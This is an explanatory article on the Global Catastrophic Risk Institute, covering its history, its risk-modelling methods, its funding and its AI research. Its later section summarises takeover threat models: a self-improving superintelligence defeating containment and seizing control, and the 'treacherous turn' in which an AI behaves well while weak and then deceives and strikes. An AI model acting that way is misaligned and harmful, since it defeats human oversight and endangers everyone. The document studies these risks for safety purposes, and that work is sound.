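# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute: its founding, its turn to AI governance and its later course

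## What is GCRI, and what did it first set out to do?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies events that could do major, lasting harm to human civilization, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid collisions and disasters from artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011. They wanted to study these dangers as a group and find the measures that would most reduce the total risk. GCRI began to concentrate on AI in about 2019.

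Both founders came from applied science. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a master's degree in electrical engineering and a doctorate in geography. His 2012 doctoral dissertation was on discounting in climate assessment, or how much less to count costs and benefits that are far off in space or time. Barrett is a risk analyst and became GCRI's director of research. According to GCRI, the two met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis. Risk analysis breaks a possible harm into the events that lead to it and estimates how likely and how severe they are, in order to inform decisions. Engineers use it on nuclear power plants, for instance. Baum (2015) said in a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum that the pair had not joined an existing institute because they saw none that could work across all the risks with rigorous methods of this kind.

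By 2015 Baum was GCRI's only full-time employee. Some people did paid part-time work, and many others contributed unpaid, often academics whose jobs overlapped with the subject. GCRI had no office, and Baum said a little steady funding kept it running. It is a project of its fiscal sponsor, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a registered charity that lends its tax status to the projects it sponsors. Donors can therefore deduct their gifts, although GCRI is not a charity in its own right.

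### What counts as a global catastrophe

The institute's name caused confusion early on because people used "global catastrophic risk" in different ways. *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, records two common meanings of the related term "existential risk". The narrow one is the risk that all humans die. The broader one, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom uses, also covers events that would greatly diminish what humanity and its descendants ever achieve. Uses of "global catastrophic risk" varied even more. Some people used it much as Bostrom used "existential risk", while others included disasters on the scale of the Second World War, which killed tens of millions without clearly changing humanity's long-run course.

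Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, could therefore mistake GCRI for a group concerned with lesser disasters. Baum told them that it focused on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to the broader sense of existential risk. GCRI's own "About" page leaves room for the confusion, because it describes events that could "significantly harm or even destroy" civilization without mentioning permanence.

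In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) argue for putting permanence at the centre of the definition of global catastrophe. Other writers had set thresholds, such as the death of a quarter of humanity or somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths, which Baum and Barrett call arbitrary. They assume that a person's welfare counts equally whenever and wherever that person lives. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so most of what a catastrophe could destroy lies in the future, and what happens afterwards matters most. Humanity might die out, survivors might carry on in a reduced state until the planet becomes uninhabitable, or civilization might recover, perhaps after a long delay.

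This puts Baum and Barrett at odds with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who famously argued that the gap between killing 99 percent of people and killing everyone is far larger than the gap between peace and killing 99 percent. They reply that this is true only if the surviving one percent rebuild fairly quickly. If the survivors never rebuild, killing 99 percent is about as bad as killing everyone. They accept that the same reasoning has an awkward consequence. If small losses can also persist forever, saving one life for certain might compare well with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction, though they leave that comparison open.

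The argument depends heavily on its premise about future people, which many readers will reject. Nuclear war would still matter a great deal to someone who cares only about people now alive. A harder, practical problem is that GCRI defined its subject by the aftermath of global catastrophes, which Baum and Barrett call the largest area of uncertainty in the field and a poorly studied one. Even for asteroids, the best understood of these dangers, researchers can calculate the energy of a collision but cannot say whether civilization would recover from it.

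### One study for all the risks

In February 2015 GCRI announced a new flagship project, the integrated assessment. Baum described GCRI's earlier work as an ad hoc, unfocused mix of projects, and called that his biggest mistake. In *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?*, Baum (2015) wrote that the new project "puts all the global catastrophic risks (GCRs) into one integrated study." As an example of a dispute it might settle, he noted that some people think emerging technologies pose the biggest risk and want research on safe AI, while others think global warming does and want a carbon tax. He declined to guess who was right before doing the research.

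The plan had three steps. GCRI would first estimate how likely and how severe each risk was, and how the risks affected one another. It would then ask how much each possible measure would reduce them, at what cost, and with what moral or legal difficulties. Last came a check against what others were already doing, to find where extra effort would add most. Baum and Barrett put the core of this into a formula for the cost-effectiveness of an action *a*:

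cost-effectiveness of *a* = (P₀ − Pₐ) × X / Cₐ

P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, Pₐ the probability with it, Cₐ the cost, and X the severity of the catastrophe. If X is the same for all catastrophes, it cancels when one compares two actions, so nobody has to estimate the value of the whole future. The task is then to choose the set of actions that lowers the probability most within a budget. Suppose a funder has $10 million. One project costs all of it and cuts the probability by 3 in 10,000, while two others cost $5 million each and cut it by 2 in 10,000 each. The two smaller projects are better because together they cut the probability by 4 in 10,000 for the same money. Baum and Barrett acknowledge that the simplification has limits, since catastrophes differ in severity and X may not cancel if it is infinite.

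The example also assumes that the effects of the two smaller projects can be added together, which is often not true of these risks. This is the main argument against analyzing the risks one at a time. A food stockpile helps after a nuclear war, an asteroid collision or a volcanic eruption, each of which could block sunlight and ruin harvests, so an analyst who counts only one of the three will undervalue it. Other measures lower one risk and raise another. Baum's 2019 paper on nuclear explosives for asteroid deflection concerns such a case. The explosives might push an asteroid off course, but a reason to keep or develop them may also affect the risk of nuclear war. Baum and Barrett see the same tradeoff in a very powerful AI, which might cause a catastrophe or prevent several others. The decision to switch it on therefore depends partly on how dangerous it is to wait.

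One catastrophe can also cause another. Baum cited a 2013 paper in which he and colleagues analysed a "double catastrophe", a climate engineering disaster brought on by some other disaster. A society might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, where they need constant replacement because they fall out. If a war or a pandemic brought that society down, the spraying would stop and the suppressed warming would return quickly, just when the survivors were least able to cope. Researchers who studied the war and the climate separately would miss this risk.

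Baum and Barrett point out that when one measure reduces several risks, it matters less which risk is larger, so rough numbers may be enough. The assessment most needed good numbers for measures that reduce one risk but increase another, because a change in the estimates can reverse the conclusion about whether to use them. Good numbers were also hardest to get in these cases.

GCRI also wanted its results to reach people who could act on them, and to learn from those people what they could realistically do. Presenting the findings is sometimes enough. Mikhail Gorbachev said that research on nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, influenced his arms policy. Because it often isn't enough, Baum and Barrett suggest tying the risk to something the audience already cares about, as the 2014 Ukraine crisis made possible for nuclear weapons, or not mentioning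 the risk at all. For example, people may cycle for their health and also cut emissions. In 2015 Baum said the achievement he was proudest of was GCRI's contacts with officials and experts on nuclear weapons, including talks at the United Nations.

GCRI never came close to completing the assessment. Baum thought a budget of up to about $1 million a year would suit it, far more than GCRI had, and most institutional funders supported work on only one risk at a time, so GCRI pieced the research together from other projects. Three years later Baum and Barrett still described their paper as a concept and "some initial work", and in *Global Catastrophes* they proposed integrated assessment as a research agenda (Baum and Barrett 2018). The 2018 papers group the risks and the remedies and explain how to compare them, but do not rank them. Baum had already acknowledged in 2015 that there might be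 no single best risk to work on, because people differ in what they can do.

### A model of nuclear war by mistake

Baum pointed to the work on nuclear war as an example of what the assessment would look like. The central piece is Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). They define a war as inadvertent if one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. This differs from an accident or an unauthorised launch, where a weapon goes off without any order from the leaders. The figures below come from the June 2013 preprint.

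The model follows a warning up the American chain of command. A first sign of attack from one kind of sensor, such as a satellite that detects hot exhaust gas, triggers a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor, usually radar, also detects an attack, officers call a Threat Assessment Conference. If their confidence is high, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president and the secretary of defense, who must decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles could cripple a coordinated response. A false signal must pass every stage to cause a mistaken war. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works similarly. They also assumed that both sides require less evidence in a crisis, when one unresolved alarm from a single kind of sensor might be enough.

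They drew these paths as a fault tree, a diagram that joins events with "and" and "or". The rate of war comes from multiplying the number of false alarms of each kind per year by the probability that each later safeguard fails, then adding the results. If that rate is *x* wars per year, the probability of at least one war in *t* years is 1 − e^(−xt).

Time is one of the safeguards. Barrett and colleagues assumed that a first-stage alarm takes *y* minutes on average to resolve, and that the chance it is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−w/y). Their central value for *y* is 3.5. In the model, Russian leaders have about 16 minutes if they face an apparent attack by land-based missiles during a crisis, and a false alarm has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of lasting that long. An apparent attack from a submarine close to the coast leaves them practically no time, so the alarm will almost certainly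 still be unresolved.

Some of the model's inputs come from historical records. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held from 43 to 255 Missile Display Conferences a year. It held two Threat Assessment Conferences in each of three of those years and none in the other four. For the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis, the model used 2 percent as the most likely value, equivalent to one Cuban missile crisis in fifty years, with a range of 0 to 6 percent.

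There is almost no historical data on the decision to launch. The only case in calm times was in 1995, when Russia's warning system took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile and Russia's leaders did not launch. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability of launch between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on that case, which gives an average of one in three. They found no applicable case during a crisis and let that probability fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

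They then drew values for all the inputs 10,000 times and calculated the yearly probability of war for each draw.

| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm or in crisis | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The median in the first row is about one chance in 110 each year. The top of the range is 350 times the bottom in the first row and 5,000 times in the second. The factors that contributed most to this spread were the minutes available for a decision, the number of second-stage alarms, the split between land-based and submarine missiles, and the probability that a leader would launch. The probability of nuclear terrorism, another possible source of false warnings, was also very uncertain but contributed little to the spread, because ordinary false alarms are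 much more common. Much of the spread therefore comes from ignorance about how a few people would behave in a few minutes, and more computing would not narrow it.

When Barrett and colleagues lowered the assumed number of false alarms, the estimated risk fell by less than one would expect. Fewer past alarms mean fewer recorded cases of officers rightly dismissing one, so the statistical method assigns a higher chance that they will pass the next one on. This is a reasonable way to handle scarce data, but the higher chance is a product of the method, not a finding about warning centres.

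The checks on the result are weak. Thirty-seven years without such a war are statistically compatible with any yearly probability up to about 8 percent, and Barrett and colleagues conceded that many readers would find this limit too high to be useful. Their median is supported only weakly by its closeness to the engineer Martin Hellman's earlier estimate of about 1 percent a year, because his figure covers nuclear war from all causes and the 2013 model uses his crisis rate. The false-alarm data were thirty years old. Barrett and colleagues thought their crisis rate was probably too high, because it is based mostly on Cold War experience, but that the model's overall estimate might still be too low, because it omits many things that could go wrong. They advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to any single value.

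The comparisons between policies are more useful. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.009 to 0.003. It would fall to 0.005 if only one country did so, or if both lowered their alert level half of the time. These ratios still depend on the model, but less on the inputs that nobody can estimate precisely. In keeping with the integrated assessment, a non-technical summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies cautions that before recommending either step, one should find out how it would affect other risks, including deliberate nuclear war.

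In *New Paper*, a post announcing the study, Baum gave Barrett most of the credit and worried that quoting any number would give readers a false sense of precision. Five years later GCRI widened the model and dropped the numbers. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover every route to war between any nuclear-armed states and identified 14 scenarios. In six, a state deliberately strikes first after a conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis escalates, whether intentionally or not. In four, a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, is mistaken for one. The last four are false alarms caused by military exercises, harmless events, human error or faulty equipment.

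Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, perhaps the largest such collection at the time. Using them to estimate the probability of nuclear war would require judging how close each one came to war, and historians disagree about that. By some accounts, a Soviet submarine commander ordered a nuclear torpedo readied during the Cuban missile crisis and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him, but by others the submarine never came near to firing. Counting past nuclear wars doesn't give a reliable rate either. One in 72 years would suggest a rate of 1 in 72 per year, but that war, World War II, began before the bomb existed and ended with only one country holding it. Baum and colleagues concluded that estimates at that stage would involve a lot of guesswork and would probably be quite wrong.

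### Are the numbers worth having?

Other researchers had been less reluctant to estimate probabilities. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. They judged the methods behind these claims by how well each uses the scarce evidence, how it handles uncertainty, whether a small research group can apply it, and whether its results help with policy. No method was best on all four criteria. They also found that researchers on existential risk often repeat figures from poorly executed studies when sounder ones exist.

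Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, which differed by more than seven orders of magnitude although both used the same simple model. They write that Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. That criticism also bears on GCRI's 2013 model, although Barrett and colleagues suspected that Hellman's crisis rate was too high. Beard and colleagues still want numbers, because setting priorities and comparing risks require them. They recommend wider use of structured expert surveys such as the Delphi technique, in which panel members give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own.

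Baum replied the same year with *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. He accepted the aim, writing in a GCRI newsletter that many decisions could depend on how people quantify these risks. He added that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past events alone are not enough to quantify them. His main reservation was that the methods a small group can easily use tend to be less rigorous. Beard, Rowe and Fox answered in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020) that they accepted this trade-off and broadly agreed with him, but thought the field was still so far from good practice that it could easily improve both rigour and ease of use. They also argued that the standard a number has to meet depends on its intended use, and that a term like "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgement as well as a description.

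The two sides disagree less than their exchange of replies suggests. Both think that bad numbers spread too freely and that some decisions need numbers anyway. They differ on how much the numbers can be improved with little effort, and the 2013 model would be a fair test of this. In that model, the chance of a launch in a crisis ranges from 0 to 1 because there were no past cases to estimate it from. A panel of former officers and officials might narrow that range, or its members might disagree too widely to do so.

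## Who paid for GCRI, and did the money turn it toward AI?

GCRI had very little money. By its own account of its finances in 2018, it had run for several years on $100,000 to $150,000 a year and had used up its funds each year. Baum often accepted pay well below the market rate to keep it going. The field was small when GCRI started. In an early overview, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy named seven organisations that worked on global catastrophic risks in general, and the two largest each had a budget of about $1.1 million a year.

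### Twenty grants

In his CV of May 2025, Baum lists twenty grants and donations to GCRI. He calls these "select major items", so the true totals are higher. In the table, SFF stands for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises donors such as the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn on which grants to make.

| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | $8,400 | Donation |
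| 2012 | Skoll Global Threats Fund | $8,658 | Survey of social science research services on climate change |
| 2013–14 | US Department of Homeland Security | $50,000 | Catastrophic risks from emerging technologies |
| 2014 | Global Challenges Foundation | $3,000 | Global Challenges Report |
| 2014–15 | US Department of Homeland Security | $35,000 | Extension of the work on emerging technologies |
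| 2015 | Global Challenges Foundation | $55,000 | Probability and impact of nuclear war; quarterly report on global risk |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Safe ways to develop artificial superintelligence |
| 2015–16 | US Department of Homeland Security | $50,000 | Last stage of the work on emerging technologies |
| 2015–16 | US Department of Homeland Security | $50,000 | Authentication failures in computer infrastructure |
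| 2017 | Gordon Irlam | $15,000 | Geopolitics of AI |
| 2018 | Gordon Irlam | $60,000 | Interviews on projects to build artificial general intelligence |
| 2018 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $25,000 | None given |
| 2018 | Gordon Irlam | $250,000 | AI projects in 2019 |
| 2019 | Gordon Irlam | $250,000 | AI projects in 2020 |
| 2020 | Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, through SFF | $140,000 | General support |
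| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $209,000 | General support |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $48,000 | General support |
| 2021 | Gordon Irlam | $200,000 | AI projects in 2021 |
| 2022 | Gordon Irlam | $200,000 | AI projects in 2022 |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $53,000 | General support |

The nine entries up to 2016 total about $360,000. Just over half of that, $185,000, came from the Department of Homeland Security. The only grant specifically for AI was $100,000 in 2015 from a programme of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies.

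The eleven entries from 2017 to 2024 total $1.45 million, four times as much. Irlam's six gifts, all for AI, make up $975,000 of that, or 67 percent. Another $450,000 came through SFF and $25,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

### Gordon Irlam's gifts

Irlam is president of a small foundation in Los Altos, California, that bears his name. The grants database Granted AI lists the foundation's assets at about $3.1 million and records seven grants totaling $806,000 to four recipients. GCRI's main backer was therefore not one of the field's big funders, and a large part of his foundation's giving went to GCRI.

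He began with small sums. In 2018 he paid for interviews about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. Late that year he gave $250,000 for work in 2019. According to GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), the institute had never raised more than about $200,000 in a year.

GCRI announced the gift with a statement from Irlam, who praised its work on a very small budget and noted that few other American organisations covered the same issues. He expected advanced AI to change society profoundly, and hoped that GCRI could expand its research and outreach so that society and companies would respond to AGI in the right way.

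Most of the money paid Baum and Robert de Neufville, GCRI's director of communications, for a year's work on six projects. The first, on how companies govern AI, would start with outreach to people at AI companies. The second was on AI and national security. For the third, GCRI would examine how far AI ethics favours humans over other beings and propose how to handle the question. The fourth was about getting rival AI groups to cooperate, so that they don't cut corners on safety in a race to build AI first. For the fifth, GCRI would draw lessons for AI from how societies have governed other risks. The sixth was to train and mentor people who wanted to enter the field.

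Several of these continued work GCRI had already begun. The project on companies followed its papers on scepticism and misinformation about AI, and the one on AI ethics extended Baum's research. Irlam seems to have chosen the field and let GCRI choose the questions. He gave again for each of the next three years, as GCRI noted when it announced his $200,000 for 2022. That gift brought the total for the four years to $900,000.

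### General support through SFF

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund" that collects applications and has independent assessors evaluate them, to help donors decide where to give. The assessors change regularly. They are guided by the donors' priorities but can recommend groups outside those priorities. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had received the money from Tallinn, so the $25,000 that the Initiative gave GCRI in 2018 may also have come from him.

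SFF did not tie its grants to AI. Its table lists them all as general support, which GCRI could spend on work on any risk. The assessors may still have valued GCRI mostly for its AI work, but the table doesn't include their reasons.

The sources disagree about the amounts. EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* puts the total at nearly $450,000 by June 2022, while the grants in Baum's CV add up to $397,000 by then. SFF's table shows $502,000: $90,000 in two rounds of 2019, $349,000 in two rounds of 2020, $48,000 in 2021 and $15,000 in early 2022. Baum's list omits the 2019 and 2022 grants. The forum's figure fits the table without the first grant, of $60,000. SFF recorded that grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Institute", with an extra "s", so whoever added up the forum's total probably missed it.

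Including the $53,000 from 2024, SFF's grants to GCRI total $555,000. On that figure, Irlam's share of the money from 2017 to 2024 falls from 67 to 63 percent. SFF's table lists no grant to GCRI in 2023, 2025 or 2026, although the fund had grown much larger by then and expected to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round.

### The plan to raise $1.5 million

At the end of 2018 GCRI set out to raise $1.5 million to employ Baum, Barrett and de Neufville full-time for three years, with a modest sum left over for other people and expenses. Barrett and de Neufville were then earning most of their living elsewhere. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 Updates*, a forum post, Baum put the 2018 budget at about $140,000 for the equivalent of one and a half full-time workers, while the new plan came to $500,000 a year. He counted Irlam's $250,000 as the first instalment, although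 Irlam had given it for AI only.

The budget grew, but not to that level. GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) put it at about $250,000. A year later, GCRI (2020) put it at about $300,000 and planned to grow cautiously because of the pandemic. The budget peaked at about $400,000 in GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021). By GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), it had fallen to about $350,000, and GCRI was no longer seeking money to enlarge its team.

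These four budgets total $1.3 million, less than the $1.4 million from Irlam's four yearly gifts and SFF's grants up to mid-2022. GCRI thus came close to raising its target, but it took longer than planned, spent the money on a smaller operation, and depended on two sources for nearly all of its funding.

Baum gave several reasons for GCRI's difficulties in 2018. Funders prefer large organisations, which makes it hard for small ones to grow. The National Science Foundation and most government programmes favour risks that seem more probable and less speculative, and the Homeland Security programme that had supported GCRI was no longer active. He also admitted he had "not always been the most capable fundraiser."

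### The statement after FTX

In March 2022 GCRI applied to a new and very rich funder, the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency company FTX, which turned it down. In September GCRI declined an offer to join a project that the fund was paying for, because the project didn't suit it. FTX collapsed later that year amid allegations of fraud, and groups that had taken its money risked having to return it.

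GCRI disclosed all this in a statement on the ethics of funding sources. It admitted that it had never considered whether seeking this money might be wrong, and concluded that it should have been more careful. Cryptocurrency was known for its volatility and its links to crime, and American prosecutors had already charged an earlier cryptocurrency donor to the field, Ben Delo, with failing to prevent money laundering. GCRI concluded that such money needs closer scrutiny, but not that one should refuse all of it.

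The statement also covers harm to people other than the recipient. Donors can use gifts to repair a bad reputation and then go on doing harm. Scientists who took money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein risked helping him do this. A funder with a stake in the results can also bias research, an ongoing concern when oil companies fund climate science. GCRI promised to prefer funders who raise no such problems and to examine each one in proportion to the size of the gift. It would refuse money that carried serious risks, though it had no precise formula for deciding when. It would also encourage the rest of the field to keep high standards.

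GCRI acknowledged in the same statement that much of its money came from a few large funders. It discussed what a bad donor might do, but not how an honest donor with one strong interest can change what a small institute studies.

### Did the money set the agenda?

GCRI said openly that funding was at least part of the reason it turned toward AI. In 2018 Baum listed seven topics that GCRI wanted to work on, and GCRI told its supporters that the mix would depend largely on what it could get funding for, which had lately been mainly AI. Funders still mostly paid for work on single risks, so GCRI had raised more money in recent years by emphasising particular risks, especially AI and nuclear weapons. It admitted that this left many cross-risk questions unaddressed.

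A year later GCRI reported that its funding had been mainly for AI, "so that has been our primary focus." It had done no work that year on nanotechnology or on the aftermath of catastrophes, which is central to its own definition of a global catastrophe. It said it would "especially appreciate" money for cross-risk work. In both 2021 and 2022 it attributed its focus on AI to Irlam's funding, and all nine publications it listed in 2021 were on AI.

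The publications are weaker evidence than they seem, as the other years show.

| Year | Irlam's gift for that year | As a share of GCRI's budget | Publications GCRI listed | On AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $250,000 | about 100% | 5 | 1 |
| 2020 | $250,000 | about 83% | 7 | 3 |
| 2021 | $200,000 | about 50% | 9 | 9 |
| 2022 | $200,000 | about 57% | 9 | 1 |

The yearly count of AI publications does not track the funding, partly because papers take a long time to appear. Three papers from 2021, on corporate governance, collective action and the place of nonhumans in AI ethics, match projects that Irlam funded with his 2018 gift. These matches are better evidence of his influence than the count of nine out of nine, which includes a forum post and a paper led by a researcher in Stockholm. The only AI-related paper of 2022 is on the value of natural and artificial nonhumans. GCRI gave much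 of its attention that year to the war in Ukraine, and some of the AI projects Irlam had funded were still unfinished at the end of the year.

Baum's interest in AI is also older than any of these grants. In January 2011, the year he co-founded GCRI, he, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published an assessment by experts of how long it would take to reach human-level AI. He then mostly left the subject alone. None of the seventeen journal articles in his CV for 2012 to 2016 has AI in its title, but six of the eight from 2017 and 2018 are about it. Irlam's large gifts can't explain that change, because the first paid for work in 2019.

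The Future of Life Institute's $100,000 grant may have drawn GCRI toward AI some years before Irlam did. Two of the 2017 articles, one on how superintelligence could lead to catastrophe and one on why experts disagree about it, are close to the grant's subject. But Baum and Barrett presumably sought the grant because the subject already interested them.

GCRI was also free to choose how to spend more than a third of the money it received from Irlam's yearly gifts and SFF between late 2018 and mid-2022, which was general support. Some of its work in those years was on asteroids, the pandemic and methods of estimating risk. But at the end of 2019, GCRI planned to continue its AI work regardless of what new funding it received, because it had momentum and unfinished projects. The restricted gifts therefore probably influenced how it spent the unrestricted ones.

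Not every funder required work to focus on a single risk. SFF's assessors recommended $979,000 in 2021 and $1,159,000 in 2023 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on food supplies after a catastrophe. Such work would help with several of the risks GCRI compared. By then large sums were available for practical cross-risk work, but GCRI did not get them.

Without Irlam, GCRI would probably still have worked on AI, but on a smaller scale and as one of its seven topics. That fits what Baum wrote in 2018, before the large gifts had paid for anything. He said GCRI saw plenty of good opportunities in AI and was happy to pursue them, but that the other topics deserved attention and funding too.

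## What did GCRI's AI work find, and whom did it reach?

GCRI's main AI research began with the kind of model it had built for nuclear war and later moved on to the companies that develop AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) sets out the events that could lead to a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than people in every respect. No such AI existed, and some scholars doubted that anyone could ever build one, but Barrett and Baum thought the stakes justified the analysis even if the chance was small.

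### A fault tree for superintelligence

Their model, ASI-PATH, covers one kind of scenario. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. Each version creates a more intelligent one, a process known as takeoff, until the result is a superintelligence. It gains enough of an advantage over humanity to take over the world, and then uses that advantage in a way that causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must hold for this to happen:

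1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains its advantage.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the product of the six probabilities:

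P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆

Strictly, each probability must be the chance of a condition given that the earlier conditions hold. P₃, for instance, is the chance that containment fails for an AI that people have built.

Barrett and Baum subdivided several of the conditions. A seed AI might match human intelligence in all respects, be a computer simulation of a scanned human brain, or be a "self-improvement specialist", weaker than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. Takeoff might be too fast for anyone to intervene, or slow enough for people to correct the AI along the way. An early seed AI might take off more slowly because it would run on weaker hardware, but its designers would have had less time to make it safe.

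They also identified points where people could intervene. Review boards could stop risky projects, for example, though a board might have no power over research in other countries and might never hear of secret projects. Engineers could confine the AI, or use some AIs to restrain others.

Barrett and Baum were least sure about the AI's goals. Some researchers wanted a mathematical proof that its goals would stay safe, completed before anyone switched it on. Others preferred to train it with rewards and punishments during a slow takeoff, somewhat as parents raise a child. Nobody knew whether one successful safety measure would be enough or several were needed, so Barrett and Baum labelled two junctions in the tree "AND/OR?". If two measures each fail half the time, independently of each other, the chance of unsafe goals is one in four if either measure is enough and three in four if both are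 needed.

Barrett and Baum's account of containment has a similar ambiguity, apparently by accident. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the measures to hold a superintelligence fail, and then restate this as requiring both failures. Anyone who wanted to put numbers into the model would first have to settle which is meant. Barrett and Baum didn't include any numbers because they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research.

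### Putting numbers on a disagreement

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) tried to quantify three points on which Bostrom disagreed with Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about whether people would notice in time that an AI had bad values. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel thought an AI would give itself away before it learned to deceive, because lies are hard to maintain. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble". The two men also disagreed about how hard it is to give an AI values that people would approve of. Bostrom expected an AI to protect whatever goals it had, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. Goertzel suggested that very intelligent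 minds might converge on the same values, though he admitted that people might find some versions of those values abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability, then weighted each position by how plausible they found it. They set the model's other three probabilities to 1 for convenience.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted result |
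|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| All three (product) | 0.51 | 0.10 | | 0.25 |

The first weighted result is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. Multiplying the three weighted results gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

That figure should not be treated as a forecast, because Baum and colleagues made up the numbers behind it themselves, based on Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments. By their own account they put little effort into the numbers, and they warned that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also thought the creation of a seed AI was far from certain. If its probability were 0.1 instead of 1, the result would drop to 2.5 percent. If both experts were wrong, the result could be almost anything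 between 0 and 1.

The method of averaging also affects the result. Baum and colleagues gave the two experts equal weight on each condition and got 26 percent. Averaging the experts' final answers, 51 and 10 percent, gives about 31 percent. The first method allows for Bostrom to be right about containment and Goertzel about goals, while the second treats each man's views as a whole.

The exercise is more useful for finding which disagreements matter. Bostrom's position on containment gives a probability only 1.2 times as high as Goertzel's, but on the two questions about goals the ratios are 2.25 and 1.9. Most of the gap between the two totals therefore comes from the questions about goals, although this too depends on the values Baum and colleagues chose. They also give their reasons. For example, they gave Goertzel's view of deception a weight of 0.9 partly because the AI systems of 2017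 could recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people by lying. A reader who thinks later systems have changed this can adjust the weight and recalculate the totals.

Baum and colleagues applied the model to the practical question of how strictly to confine an AI. Cutting the AI off from the outside world makes containment more likely to succeed, but it also limits what the AI can learn about human values, which could make safe goals less likely. Bostrom favoured strict isolation and Goertzel an open project, and each seemed to focus mainly on one side of this tradeoff. Baum and colleagues could not say which effect is larger, because nobody had measured how either probability changes as confinement gets stricter.

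Other researchers still work on the same problem, and a decade after ASI-PATH, the missing numbers are still the main obstacle. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a model of the major pathways to superintelligence catastrophe, apparently ASI-PATH. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for decisions such as which safeguards to prioritize or how much risk to accept.

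### Counting the AGI projects

The models represented the builders of AI only in the abstract. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was an attempt to identify them by listing every active project to build AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the survey with a wider search.

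They searched earlier surveys, the field's journal and conference proceedings, and the web. In 2020 they added Crunchbase, a company database, GitHub, a code-sharing site, and suggestions from readers. A project counted as active if it had published any update in the past three years, even if it had since closed. They classified each project by its institution, home country, size, stated goals, military connections, attention to safety and whether it shared its code.

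Most of the increase from 45 projects in the 2017 survey to 72 in the 2020 survey came from a wider search. Fitzgerald and colleagues used that search to recount the projects that had been active in 2017 and found 70.

| | Found in 2017 | Active in 2017, recounted in 2020 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
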